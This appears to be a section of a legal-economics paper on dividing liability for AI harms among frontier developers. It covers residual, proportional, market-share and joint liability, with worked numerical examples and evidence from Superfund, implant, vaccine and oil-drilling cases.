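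### Making rivals cover what a bankrupt firm cannot pay

The proposal closest to share-based liability, Friedman's (2025) *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would make developers pay for harm that their competitors are known to have caused. Friedman notes that no AI company could pay for a large enough catastrophe, and compares the possible losses with Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Under his rule, if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would together cover the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty funds, through which insurance companies pay the claims of a failed insurer.

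Each developer would contribute in proportion to its riskiness. Friedman suggests estimating riskiness with a formula that includes the computing power a firm uses, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The US agency that insures bank deposits uses broadly similar formulas to set what each bank pays. Friedman does not give weights for these measures, so the following invented example weights them equally.

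| Firm | Share of computing power | Share of parameters | Share of revenue | Riskiness (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 10% | 15% |

If firm C's model causes a $10 billion loss and C can pay only $1 billion, A and B must pay the other $9 billion. Their riskiness scores are in the ratio 60 to 25, so A pays about $6.4 billion and B about $2.6 billion.

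Friedman expects this threat to make developers monitor each other. If C has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing the loss, the expected harm is $100 million, of which C expects to pay only $10 million, A about $64 million and B about $26 million. Suppose A has a safety tool that would halve C's risk but would cost $20 million to adapt for C. Under ordinary liability, the tool would save C $5 million and the others nothing, so nobody would pay for it. Under Friedman's rule, it would save A $32 million, so A would have reason to pay the whole cost even if B contributed nothing.

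Friedman argues that this would also weaken the race between developers. A company that moves staff and computing power from improving its models to making them safe may fall behind less careful competitors, and cannot easily profit from safety tools that others can copy. If it had to help pay for its competitors' disasters, it would benefit from giving them those tools. He imagines agreements on safety practices and outside audits, and mutual insurance like that of large American law firms. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be lawful under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

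Proportional liability gives firms much less reason to watch their competitors, because what one firm owes does not change when another becomes safer. Market-share liability gives each firm a stake in the others' safety but weakens its incentive to take care itself. Under Friedman's rule, a solvent developer still pays in full for the harm its own model causes, so it keeps the full benefit of preventing that harm.

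His formula is less convincing as a way to reward safety. He expects a developer to pay less if it is less risky, but computing power, parameters and revenue mostly measure its size. If A added better safeguards to the same model, none of the three figures would fall, and A would owe just as much for C's failure. A formula that included test results or past incidents would reward care better, but it would raise the same measurement problems as a risk-adjusted market share.

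There is also no direct evidence that AI companies would monitor each other. Friedman argues from incentives and from comparisons with insurers and law firms. A developer might struggle to learn what its competitors are doing in secret. It also could not force them to use its tools, so it would have to persuade them to sign an agreement.

### The moral-hazard objection

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the cost. A developer might become careless if it knew that its competitors would pay for its disasters. Friedman's main safeguard is an exhaustion threshold, under which competitors pay nothing until the responsible developer has paid all it can. C would lose its $1 billion before A and B paid anything. C would lose the same amount under ordinary liability, so the rule would give it no new financial reason to take risks.

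Friedman doubts that the threshold should be absolute. A developer might be close to an important safety discovery when it fails, and its staff and technology could end up with a less scrupulous company. He therefore considers other triggers, such as a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer can pay or a decision by a public authority. These triggers could weaken the developer's incentives. If the other firms began to pay once C had paid $500 million, C's expected cost in the example would fall from $10 million a year to $5 million. To offset this, he suggests treating the other firms' payments as loans that the responsible developer must repay, or denying it government grants.

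He points out that moral hazard already exists when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might do. At present, victims bear the cost of that extra risk. His rule would transfer the cost to other developers, who have more power than victims to reduce the risk. The more recklessly one developer behaved, the more reason the others would have to intervene.

The rule is harder to reconcile with corrective justice than share-based liability is. Any of the five companies might have produced a cloned voice whose source is unknown, but once a court has identified C as the source, A and B are known not to have caused the loss. Their payments would look more like a compulsory insurance levy than damages for a wrong, so the rule would almost certainly need a statute.

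### One $10 billion loss

Friedman's rule applies only after a court has found a particular firm liable. He describes it as a way to allocate what remains unpaid, and accepts that it would have little effect if courts rarely held developers liable. This limit matters when nobody can trace the harm to a particular firm. Suppose that attackers use an AI model to shut down a power grid, causing a $10 billion loss. The evidence suggests a 50 per cent chance that they used A's model, 30 per cent for B's and 20 per cent for C's. As before, C can pay only $1 billion, and A and B can pay whatever they owe. The table shows what each firm finally pays if all other elements of the claim are satisfied.

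| What the court knows | Rule | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Victims receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C's model was used | Ordinary liability | $0 | $0 | $1bn | $1bn |
| C's model was used | Ordinary, with residual liability | $6.4bn | $2.6bn | $1bn | $10bn |
| Source unknown | Ordinary, with residual liability | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Source unknown | Proportional, several | $5bn | $3bn | $1bn | $9bn |
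| Source unknown | Joint and several | $5.6bn | $3.4bn | $1bn | $10bn |
| Source unknown | Proportional, with residual liability | $5.7bn | $3.3bn | $1bn | $10bn |

If the court knows that C's model was used, a share rule for unknown sources does not apply, and residual liability raises the victims' compensation from $1 billion to $10 billion. The Future of Life Institute's bills would not make A or B liable, because neither worked on C's model. They would help the victims only if another company in C's supply chain was liable and could pay.

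If the source is unknown, the positions reverse. No firm is more than 50 per cent likely to be responsible, so the court finds nobody liable and residual liability never applies. Proportional liability gives the victims $9 billion, because C cannot pay $1 billion of its share. Joint and several liability covers the missing $1 billion, but a court would have to apply the rule from the case of the two hunters to all three developers, and judges who worry about charging innocent firms would object to it most.

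The last row combines two of the rules, which Friedman's proposal allows because it does not depend on how courts decide who is liable in the first place. C owes $2 billion under proportional liability, and A and B cover the half it cannot pay. A and B end up paying almost the same as under joint and several liability, but under that rule the victims could demand the entire $10 billion from A, which would then have to recover B's part itself.

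## How frontier developers would respond

Frontier developers can pay most damages awards, so liability should affect their decisions more than those of a small firm with few assets. But they could cause losses larger than everything they own, and they control much of the evidence about what their models did. A share rule could influence how much they spend on preventing disasters, what records they keep and how hard they look for faults in their models. Nobody appears to have measured these effects among AI firms, so the arguments rely on economic models and experience in other fields, such as medicine and pollution.

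### Losses larger than the firm's assets

Once damages exceed a firm's assets, raising them further has no effect on the firm. Ramakrishnan illustrates this judgment-proof problem with a developer that has less than $1 trillion in assets. The developer can release a model in a way that creates a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, or in a more profitable way that creates a 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the developer everything it has, so it chooses the more profitable release, even though that adds $40 billion of expected harm.

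Under negligence, a jury might take the safer release as evidence that the developer took reasonable care. Suppose the developer has $900 billion, and the safer release would lower the chance that it is found careless from 90 to 50 per cent. Its expected liability would fall by $3.6 billion. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could then tell its executives that good safety practice offers some protection against insolvency, which they could not argue under strict liability.

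His second example shows that this protection has limits. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion disaster and can choose among three safety programmes. The last column assumes strict liability.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Programme plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4bn | $100m |
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2.01bn | $60m |
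| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1.05bn | $75m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive programmes. His figures support this for the advanced programme, which costs $50 million and would be worth buying if it reliably prevented a finding of carelessness, but not for the comprehensive one. The comprehensive programme costs the developer $200 million even if it never pays damages, while the basic programme costs it only $60 million even if liability is certain. The developer would need another reason to spend the extra money, such as its reputation.

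Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, conclude that damages cannot give a company enough reason to prevent harms that exceed its capitalisation, and that safety regulation should fill the gap. They also note that judges sometimes consider liability for very large losses unfair and limit it, which would weaken the incentive even for a developer that could pay.

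Dividing the loss among developers can reduce the problem. In an invented example, five developers each have $4 billion and a 1 per cent chance a year of causing a $20 billion disaster. If investigators can always trace the disaster, the developer responsible pays $4 billion and the victims bear the rest of the loss. Each developer therefore expects to pay $40 million a year, while the expected harm from its model is $200 million. If nobody can trace the disaster and proportional liability applies, each developer pays $4 billion whenever any of the five models causes one. Each then expects to pay $200 million a year, which equals the expected harm from its own model.

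Proportional liability also gives developers more incentive to take care. A developer that halved its risk would save $20 million a year if disasters were traceable, but $100 million under proportional liability, which equals the full harm avoided. It would pay more often but owe a smaller share of each loss, so it could afford more of what it owed. This works only while each firm can afford its share. A $100 billion disaster would leave each developer owing $20 billion, and a developer that created 80 per cent of the risk would owe $16 billion even for a $20 billion disaster. A single disaster would also use up all five firms' assets, leaving nothing for the victims of a second.

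### When courts demand too much care

*The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) models a firm that may be unable to pay and a court that may misjudge how much care was reasonable. In the model, it is uncertain whether the accident would have happened even if the firm had taken due care. If carelessness raised the chance of an accident from 40 to 50 per cent, there is a 20 per cent probability that it caused any accident that occurs. Under proportional liability, the careless firm pays 20 per cent of the loss. Under the paper's "full liability", it pays the whole loss, as a developer would if a jury applied the causal-link rule against it. A careful firm pays nothing under either rule.

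They find that the two rules produce the same level of care if the court's standard is correct or too low. If the standard is too high, proportional liability does better. An invented example shows why. A developer with $4.5 billion could cause a $10 billion loss. Moderate care is best for society, but the court, knowing that a disaster happened, wrongly decides that only very high care was reasonable. Psychologists call this error hindsight bias.

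| Care | Cost | Chance of loss | Care plus expected harm | Developer's cost, full liability | Developer's cost, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | 2% | $200m | $90m | $90m |
| Moderate | $60m | 1% | $160m | $105m | $80m |
| Very high | $100m | 0.8% | $180m | $100m | $100m |

Under full liability, the developer chooses low care because moderate care would not satisfy the court and very high care costs more than the risk of losing its assets. Under proportional liability, moderate care becomes the cheapest choice. It leaves the risk only slightly above what the court would accept, so if a loss occurs, there is a 20 per cent probability that the shortfall in care caused it. The developer would then owe $2 billion, which it can pay, and its expected damages are $20 million. With low care, it would owe $6 billion and lose all its assets.

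Under full liability, a developer with more than $10 billion would make the opposite mistake and pay for very high care to avoid a larger expected bill. Under proportional liability, it would choose moderate care, as the poorer firm would. Proportional liability therefore keeps the poorer firm from taking too little care and the richer one from taking too much, even though it charges them less.

Stremitzer and Tabbach also find that proportional liability does at least as well as strict liability when the court's standard of care is correct or too high. When the standard is too low, the comparison is ambiguous, because a negligence rule cannot make a firm take more care than the court requires. They think courts and regulators are more likely to set the standard too high than too low. Weil fears that judges in AI cases may set it too low by accepting established safety techniques even if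 they are inadequate. If he is right, this part of the case for proportional liability is weaker for frontier developers than for doctors, whom Stremitzer and Tabbach offer as a leading example.

Stremitzer and Tabbach's model has only one injurer. It leaves out the rivals, market shares and unidentified sources that make share-based liability controversial, so it offers no direct support for dividing losses across the AI industry. It also assumes that the court knows how likely harm is at each level of care. They consider this assumption reasonable for medical malpractice, where epidemiological data are often available, but courts have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

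The paper also gives a formula for the assets a firm needs for negligence liability to make it take the right amount of care. For each cheaper option, a regulator would divide the money the firm saves by the chance of an accident under that option, and take the highest result. In Ramakrishnan's second example, choosing the advanced programme instead of the comprehensive one saves $150 million and leaves a 0.5 per cent risk, so the developer would need $30 billion in assets, which is six times what it has but only 15 per cent of the possible loss. Under strict liability, the same developer would need $37.5 billion.

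### When it pays to keep records

Lior expects market-share liability to encourage record-keeping, but whether it would depends on what a court lets companies do with the records. In the example of the three firms whose models criminals use for break-ins, after A has halved its incidents, A's model is involved in 2.5 break-ins a year, B's in 3 and C's in 2. Each break-in causes $100 million of damage, and A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the market. Suppose that complete logs would show which break-ins involved A's model, and that B and C keep no logs.

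| Rule | A's annual bill without logs | A's annual bill with logs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proof | $0 | $250m |
| Market-share, with exculpation | $375m | $250m |
| Market-share, no exculpation, traced losses paid in full | $375m | $500m |
| Market-share, individual causal evidence barred | $375m | $375m |
| Proportional, with accurate shares | $250m | $250m |

Under ordinary proof, A gains $250 million a year by staying untraceable. Some victims would not know to look for a developer. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login was stolen may never learn that AI was involved.

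Logs save A money only when the court uses market shares and allows exculpation. They then save A $125 million a year, because A is safer than its sales suggest. They also restore A's diluted incentive to take care. A's bill was $500 million before it halved its incidents, and it now falls by $250 million, the full amount of harm A prevented. B and C would have to divide the remaining $500 million, which is the harm their own models did.

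A firm that is more dangerous than its sales suggest has the opposite incentive. If A kept no logs, B would pay $225 million for break-ins that cost $300 million, and keeping logs would raise B's bill to $300 million. Exculpation thus encourages the safer developers to keep logs first. Each one that leaves the pool makes the average remaining firm more dangerous, which can give the next safest a reason to leave too. The most dangerous developer never gains by keeping logs, so a legislature that wanted them would have to require them or penalise their absence.

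Developers might also use their records selectively. Suppose A produced its logs for the five break-ins that its rivals caused but claimed to have no logs for the 2.5 that it caused. It would pay nothing for the five and half the harm from the 2.5, or $125 million of the $250 million of harm it caused. A court could prevent this by presuming that A was responsible whenever it failed to produce logs that it normally kept. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would require records that would make this presumption easier to justify.

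The quality of the evidence also matters, because A must prove that its system did not make the recording. A can use logs to clear itself only if they cover every output that its model could have produced during the relevant period. A watermark, a signal hidden in a model's output, can show that A's system made a recording, but its absence clears A only if nobody could have removed it. A signed provenance record attached to a file has the same weakness if an attacker can remove it. Developers must also pay to store their logs and to protect their customers' privacy.

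### The case against looking for the culprit

A proposal by the economist Susan Rose-Ackerman would remove the liability incentive to keep such logs. According to Stremitzer and Tabbach, she argued in 1990 that courts in market-share cases should rely on statistics and forbid evidence about which defendant injured which plaintiff. She argued that this evidence does not improve social welfare, so the money the parties spend on it is wasted.

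Stremitzer and Tabbach go further and would usually bar evidence of causation even if it cost nothing to obtain. They give the example of a cricket ground whose fence is one foot too low. A camera could show whether a ball that injured someone would have cleared a fence of the proper height. The owner would then owe damages for the whole injury or for none of it, and would be more likely to owe more than it could pay. Without the camera, it would owe a smaller sum after every accident.

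The developer with $4.5 billion faces the same choice. If investigators could always tell whether its lack of care had caused the loss, its expected cost would be $54 million with low care and $69 million with moderate care, so it would choose low care. Uncertainty about causation leads it to choose moderate care instead. Stremitzer and Tabbach acknowledge isolated exceptions, which arise when the court's standard is too high and spending on care uses up the assets that would otherwise pay damages.

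Their reasoning also applies to the five developers facing a $20 billion disaster. Perfect logs would identify one developer, which would pay $4 billion and leave the victims $16 billion short. Without logs, the five would pay the whole loss between them. Any one of them could pay for a $100 million break-in alone, so logs would not reduce what the victims receive in that case. They would also protect safer developers from overpaying. The case for barring evidence is therefore much stronger for catastrophes than for ordinary losses.

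Catastrophes are also where the bar would seem most unfair, since it could bankrupt four developers able to prove their innocence. It might also have practical drawbacks, because a developer can use logs to detect attackers and learn how they got past its safeguards, a benefit missing from the cricket example. A court would still need some records to estimate each developer's share, even if it refused to use them to decide who caused a particular disaster.

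### Testing and disclosure

Developers also have to decide whether to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that investigates its product can cite its diligence as proof of reasonable care. But its findings may help victims prove causation, and may show that the company knew of a risk, which could expose it to punitive damages. He thinks the temptation not to look is probably stronger in AI than in industries where regulators push companies to test and disclose.

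*Raine v. OpenAI* shows how testing can help either side. The complaint alleges that the company compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI replies that it tested the model thoroughly, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model passed.

According to Ramakrishnan, strict liability would only partly solve this problem, because evidence of fault can still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Strict liability also makes evidence that a product can cause harm more costly to the company, since victims no longer have to prove carelessness as well.

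If courts adjust shares for risk, a share rule gives developers another reason to stay silent. In the earlier example, the models of A, B and C completed 2, 4 and 8 per cent of harmful requests. Suppose break-ins cost $1 billion a year and C has not tested its model. Each firm's share then depends on what the court assumes about an untested model.

| C's decision | Completion rate the court uses for C | C's annual bill |
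|---|---|---|
| Does not test | Average for A and B | $200m |
| Tests and changes nothing | 8% | $421m |
| Tests and halves its rate | 4% | $211m |
| Does not test | Presumed 10% | $476m |

If the court assumes that C is as safe as its rivals, C does better by not testing its model. If C found the fault and halved the harm it causes, it would pay $11 million more than if it had done nothing, before counting the cost of the work. If the court instead presumes a rate of 10 per cent, testing and improving the model saves C $265 million. A developer's decision to test could therefore depend more on what the court presumes when evidence is missing than on the formula for dividing the loss.

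Rivals could supply some of the missing evidence. If the court learned C's true rate, A's bill would fall from $364 million to $263 million, so A would have reason to buy access to C's model and test it. Under ordinary liability, A has no such reason, because C's faults do not affect what A owes. But A would look for results that made C's model seem dangerous, and C would do the same with A's. The court would need neutral testers, or at least an agreed set of tests, to avoid a costly contest between their experts.

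### Evidence from reforms of joint liability

Many American states have restricted joint and several liability, usually by limiting what a defendant with a small part in the harm has to pay. These reforms allow researchers to compare joint with several liability. Carvell, Currie and MacLeod, in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability* (2012), found that accidental death rates fell after states adopted the reforms. In their theoretical model, however, which rule is safer depends on whether courts can observe how careful each party was, and on how the parties' actions combine to cause the harm.

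Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, give a less clear picture. They compared states' rates of accidental death, excluding road accidents, before and after several kinds of tort reform between 1981 and 2000, controlling statistically for other influences. They associate the reforms as a whole with 24,000 fewer deaths. They examined reform of joint and several liability but do not list it among the reforms associated with a change in deaths, which include product liability reform and caps on damages for pain and suffering.

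Lower liability could save lives even if it made defendants less careful. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that it may reduce the price of medicines, safety equipment and medical care, or encourage potential victims to protect themselves. They could not tell which mechanism was responsible. States also chose when to adopt reforms and often passed several together, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one reform.

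Studies of medicine offer more specific evidence. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, a research review, describes a study by Iizuka of American hospital records from 1994 to 2007. Preventable complications fell after states reformed joint and several liability, but rose after they capped punitive damages. The review attributes the fall to doctors' greater accountability. In birth records from 1989 to 2001, Currie and MacLeod also found fewer complications of labour after joint liability reform.

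If greater accountability explains the improvement, it may be the defendants with less money who became more careful. A patient who can collect all the damages from a hospital has little reason to pursue the doctor, but when each pays only its own share, the patient must also pursue the doctor to recover in full. The studies do not show that hospitals became more careful. A frontier developer is more like the hospital, because several liability would reduce what it owes when a smaller firm cannot pay.

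The comparison with AI has other limits. Falls and poisonings caused 39 per cent of the deaths in Rubin and Shepherd's category, and such an accident may have had several contributors whose identities were never in doubt. The reforms also reduced existing liability, whereas a share rule for untraceable AI harm would create liability where victims now recover nothing. At most, the evidence suggests that a legislature adopting such a rule could choose several over joint liability without making accidents more common. Theory also gives a reason to expect this among rivals. According to *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety*, economists tend to prefer proportionate liability when parties act independently and cannot control one another.

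Research on Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up polluted land, examines how much defendants pay under joint and several liability. Suppose a clean-up costs $100 million and each defendant has an independent 50 per cent chance of losing in court. With one defendant, the government expects to recover $50 million. With two, it recovers the full cost unless both win, so it expects $75 million. If each losing defendant paid only an equal share, the government would expect $50 million however many defendants there were.

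*An Empirical Analysis of Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* (Chang and Sigman, 2014) tested this reasoning on the outcomes of federal cases and found that joint liability substantially increased recovery. NBER's summary of an earlier version, *Cost Recovery in Superfund Cases* (2010), reports that the government recovered a larger share of its costs when more parties were potentially responsible. The higher bill acts as a tax on selling polluted land, because a sale adds the buyer to the list of defendants. In the example, this tax would cost the buyer and seller a combined $25 million.

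Chang and Sigman argue in *The Effect of Joint and Several Liability Under Superfund on Brownfields* that joint liability can distort any decision that changes the number of defendants. A frontier developer might make such a decision when it licenses a model to a hospital software company. If both could be jointly liable for the same injury, the licence could raise their combined expected liability without making the model more dangerous. The size of that effect in Superfund cases may not carry over to AI, since it depends on how courts decide claims against the different parties. Higher recoveries also don't show that companies polluted less, and Superfund could not have deterred dumping that took place before Congress created it in 1980.

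## How small entrants would fare

If nobody can trace a $100 million break-in to a particular AI company, a company with 1 per cent of the market could owe the full $100 million under joint and several liability. Under market-share liability, with each company paying only its own share, it would owe $1 million. But it would owe nothing under the ordinary standard of proof, so a share rule protects small firms only compared with joint liability.

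Joint liability may also threaten small firms less than it seems to, because victims usually prefer to sue rich defendants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) explains that a claimant with a weak case profits from suing only if the defendant can pay a large award. A newcomer would be most exposed if its larger rivals were insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

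### What a 1 per cent share costs

For a small firm, dividing losses by market share replaces a rare, ruinous bill with frequent smaller ones. Suppose an industry's models cause ten break-ins a year, each costing $100 million. A newcomer with $20 million in assets has 1 per cent of the market and causes 1 per cent of the break-ins, or one every ten years on average. If investigators could trace every break-in to the firm responsible, the newcomer would face roughly a 10 per cent chance each year of a bill that would bankrupt it. Because it could lose no more than $20 million, its expected cost would be about $2 million a year. Under market-share liability it would pay $1 million for each of the ten break-ins, or $10 million a year.

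The newcomer therefore avoids sudden bankruptcy, but it must now pay for all the harm its model does, including the part that bankruptcy would have let it avoid paying. If it earns less than $10 million a year before damages, it will have to close. On Shavell's reasoning that is the right result, unless the product brings large benefits to people who do not pay for it.

The case against market shares is stronger when the newcomer is safer than its rivals. As the earlier calculation showed, a firm saves only its market share of each dollar of harm it prevents, which for this newcomer is one cent. In the table, the newcomer sells one of the industry's 100 contracts, and each of the other 99 causes $10 million of expected harm a year.

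| Newcomer | Harm it causes | Market-share bill | Proportional bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer than average | $5m | $9.95m | $5m |
| Average | $10m | $10m | $10m |
| More dangerous | $30m | $10.2m | $30m |

A $1 million safeguard that halved the harm from the newcomer's contract would prevent $5 million of losses but cut the newcomer's liability bill by only $50,000. Its customers might not pay extra for the safeguard either, since the break-ins harm other people. Meanwhile, the most dangerous newcomer pays for about a third of the harm it causes. Accurate proportional shares would correct both errors, as would a right of exculpation for a safe newcomer that could afford complete logs.

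A defendant's legal fees do not shrink with its market share. If each defendant spent $500,000 on every $100 million case, a developer with half the market would spend one cent on its defence for each dollar it owed, while the newcomer, with 1 per cent, would spend 50 cents. Combining the cases would help, as Rosenberg proposed for victims. The newcomer might escape small individual claims altogether. The father who lost $100,000 to a cloned voice could collect only $1,000 from it, less than the cost of suing.

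### Moving risk into companies that cannot pay

A small firm may be judgment-proof by accident or by design. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, describe how Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone in 1973 to a small company that two of its former employees owned. The plant polluted a river and the surrounding air. Regulators fined the small company $3.8 million, but it was worth $32 and never paid.

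Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms across the American economy between 1967 and 1980. They focused on hazards that cause disease many years after exposure, which gives companies time to arrange their affairs to avoid paying. According to van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, they found that after liability to workers rose sharply, more small firms entered the industries where workers were most often exposed to suspected carcinogens. Ringleb and Wiggins concluded that large companies had been moving their most dangerous work into separate firms.

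Another explanation, from van ’t Veld and colleagues, is that a firm with few assets can undercut a richer rival, even if no firm has divested anything, because it expects to pay for only part of the harm it does. In their model, this advantage disappears if large firms are much better at preventing accidents. Large firms are sure to gain if a firm twice the size has no more accidents in total when it spends the same on safety per unit of output. AI developers might come closer to that condition than chemical companies, because a safeguard one team builds can protect every user, although doubling the number of users would normally increase misuse.

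They also report that single-ship companies owned 29.6 per cent of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5 per cent in 1991. Some shippers were dividing their fleets to limit their liability under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, although the figures do not show how much of the rise came after the Act.

The evidence from pollution is more mixed. Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states from 1987 to 1995, as more states adopted strict liability for clean-up costs. After adjusting for the greater likelihood that states with worse spills would adopt strict liability, they found that spills became less serious under it. They also found signs that firms were passing riskier work to smaller ones. A later abstract of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, concludes more cautiously that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes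 but have not necessarily become more numerous.

All of these studies examine increases in liability, and none compares ways of dividing it. Several liability could still reward the same manoeuvre. Suppose a developer with 50 of the industry's 100 contracts moves ten of them into a subsidiary with $5 million. If untraceable harm costs $1 billion a year, the subsidiary owes $100 million but pays only $5 million, so the group saves $95 million that victims would otherwise have received. If solvent developers had to cover this shortfall in proportion to their own shares, the parent would pay about $42 million of it. A court could eliminate the group's remaining saving by treating the parent and subsidiary as one firm.

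### Implants and the companies that supplied them

Liability can harm small innovators even when nobody sues them. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its implants began to break up inside patients. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant. According to Galasso and Luo, DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every one that went to trial, but its defence took ten years and cost more than $40 million. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers did the same.

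Galasso and Luo compared patent applications for implants with those for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might themselves have discouraged research. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to other devices, and the decline affected firms of different sizes. American firms' patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which had easier access to other suppliers. Congress exempted most material suppliers from liability in 1998, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

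DuPont was in difficulty because it was the only rich defendant left. If its liability had been limited to its own contribution, it would have risked very small damages, which is a reason to divide liability. But dividing the damages would not have spared DuPont the $40 million it spent on lawyers.

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI start-ups could face a similar problem if large suppliers withdraw from risky uses. A start-up that builds a medical assistant on a frontier developer's model depends on that developer much as the implant makers depended on DuPont. If the developer had to cover any damages its small customers could not pay, it might refuse to serve hospitals.

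When claimants sue the makers themselves, the damage to innovation looks narrower. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a major lawsuit, which lasted about seven years on average, defendants were about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new product in the category at issue. Applications recovered afterwards, patenting did not slow, and the devices firms introduced during and after litigation were safer than earlier ones. The study does not cover start-ups, however, and although a leading firm can survive seven years with fewer new products, a start-up with one product may not.

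### Vaccine makers in the 1980s

Childhood vaccines are the usual example of liability driving firms out of a market. Kim, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry*, report that lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984. The average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. By 1986, two companies still made that vaccine and only one made the polio vaccine.

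It is hard to say how many vaccine makers left the market because of liability. A legal review in the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that reported decisions holding vaccine makers liable were very rare, although defending and settling claims also costs money. *Vaccine Supply* (Danzon and Pereira, 2011) analysed American vaccine licences from 1901 to 2003 and found that competition was an important cause of withdrawal. A vaccine with no competitor was less than half as likely to leave the market in a given year as one with competitors. High fixed costs leave room for only one or a few makers of each vaccine, because rivals cut prices until most of them cannot recover their investment.

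Withdrawals from the vaccine market became more common after the mid-1960s, when courts began to adopt strict product liability. But regulators were tightening their standards and the government was starting to buy vaccines at about the same time, and Danzon and Pereira could not separate the three effects. They also did not find that the compensation programme Congress created in 1986 significantly reduced withdrawals.

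That programme comes closest in this evidence to paying by share. It replaced most lawsuits over childhood vaccines with claims on a fund financed by a tax on each dose. A small maker contributes in proportion to its sales and avoids most of the cost of defending itself. Like market-share liability, however, the tax is no lower for a company that makes a vaccine more safely than its rivals. From 1988 to 1992, it was $4.56 a dose for the combined vaccine and six cents for a version without the whooping cough component, regardless of the manufacturer.

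Kim and colleagues compared production of vaccines covered by the programme with production of other vaccines between 1980 and 1995. Production of the covered vaccines rose after the reform, but wider public insurance coverage raised production of other vaccines three to six times as much. Vaccine development responded to the insurance coverage, but it responded to the liability reform only where a vaccine had a single maker. Because the reform reduced liability and introduced the tax at the same time, the rise in production does not show that dividing costs by sales helped anyone.

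### Whether liability favours incumbents

Some critics expect AI liability to entrench the largest developers. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, warns that differing state laws would favour large laboratories with compliance teams over small firms that lack the money or expertise to follow them all. It adds that regulators without technical staff might pursue small firms disproportionately. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* focuses more on the risk to innovation in general and proposes protecting companies that follow industry best practice. Under one version of the proposal, a start-up could depart from those practices and rely on insurance instead.

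A share rule would not necessarily add to the compliance work that AI Frontiers raises as a concern, because a company can owe 1 per cent of a loss without filing anything in advance. Risk-adjusted shares would create a burden if small firms had to pay for tests and expert witnesses to show how safe they were.

Evidence from oil drilling suggests that the effect depends on whether small firms must prove they can pay. In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas companies to buy insurance for environmental damage that their own assets couldn't cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, found that small firms then produced less and did less environmental damage, while most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the small drillers with the worst records left the market, and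 large drillers' violations of water protection rules barely changed.

Texas's rule favoured large firms, as the critics would predict, but partly by removing a subsidy that victims had been providing. The evidence from tankers and carcinogens suggests that thinly funded firms can gain from higher liability when there is no requirement like Texas's. A share rule would therefore tend to protect poor newcomers if it let them operate without funds. If it required funds, it would tend to exclude them, and the cost of insurance would determine how many.

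### Exempting small firms and covering their share

A legislature could spare newcomers by exempting every firm with less than, say, 2 per cent of the market. Suppose three developers hold 40, 25 and 15 per cent, and 20 small firms hold 1 per cent each. The exemption would leave 20 per cent of every untraceable loss without a payer, or $20 million of a $100 million loss.

| Who covers the missing share | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Public fund | Victim receives |
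|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $40m | $25m | $15m | $0 | $80m |
| The larger firms | $50m | $31.25m | $18.75m | $0 | $100m |
| A public fund | $40m | $25m | $15m | $20m | $100m |

If nobody covers the exempt small firms' share of damages, victims subsidise those firms. If the larger firms cover it, as in Washington's version of market-share liability, their cost per sale rises by a quarter and the exempt firms can undercut them. The uncovered share then grows as customers switch. A public fund would move the cost to taxpayers instead. American states have used such funds to clean up polluted land when the company responsible is insolvent or no longer exists.

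Insolvency can also leave victims without full compensation, even when no legislature chose that outcome. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, BP could pay tens of billions of dollars in costs. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2011) point out that if a smaller company had caused the spill, victims would have received partial compensation at best.

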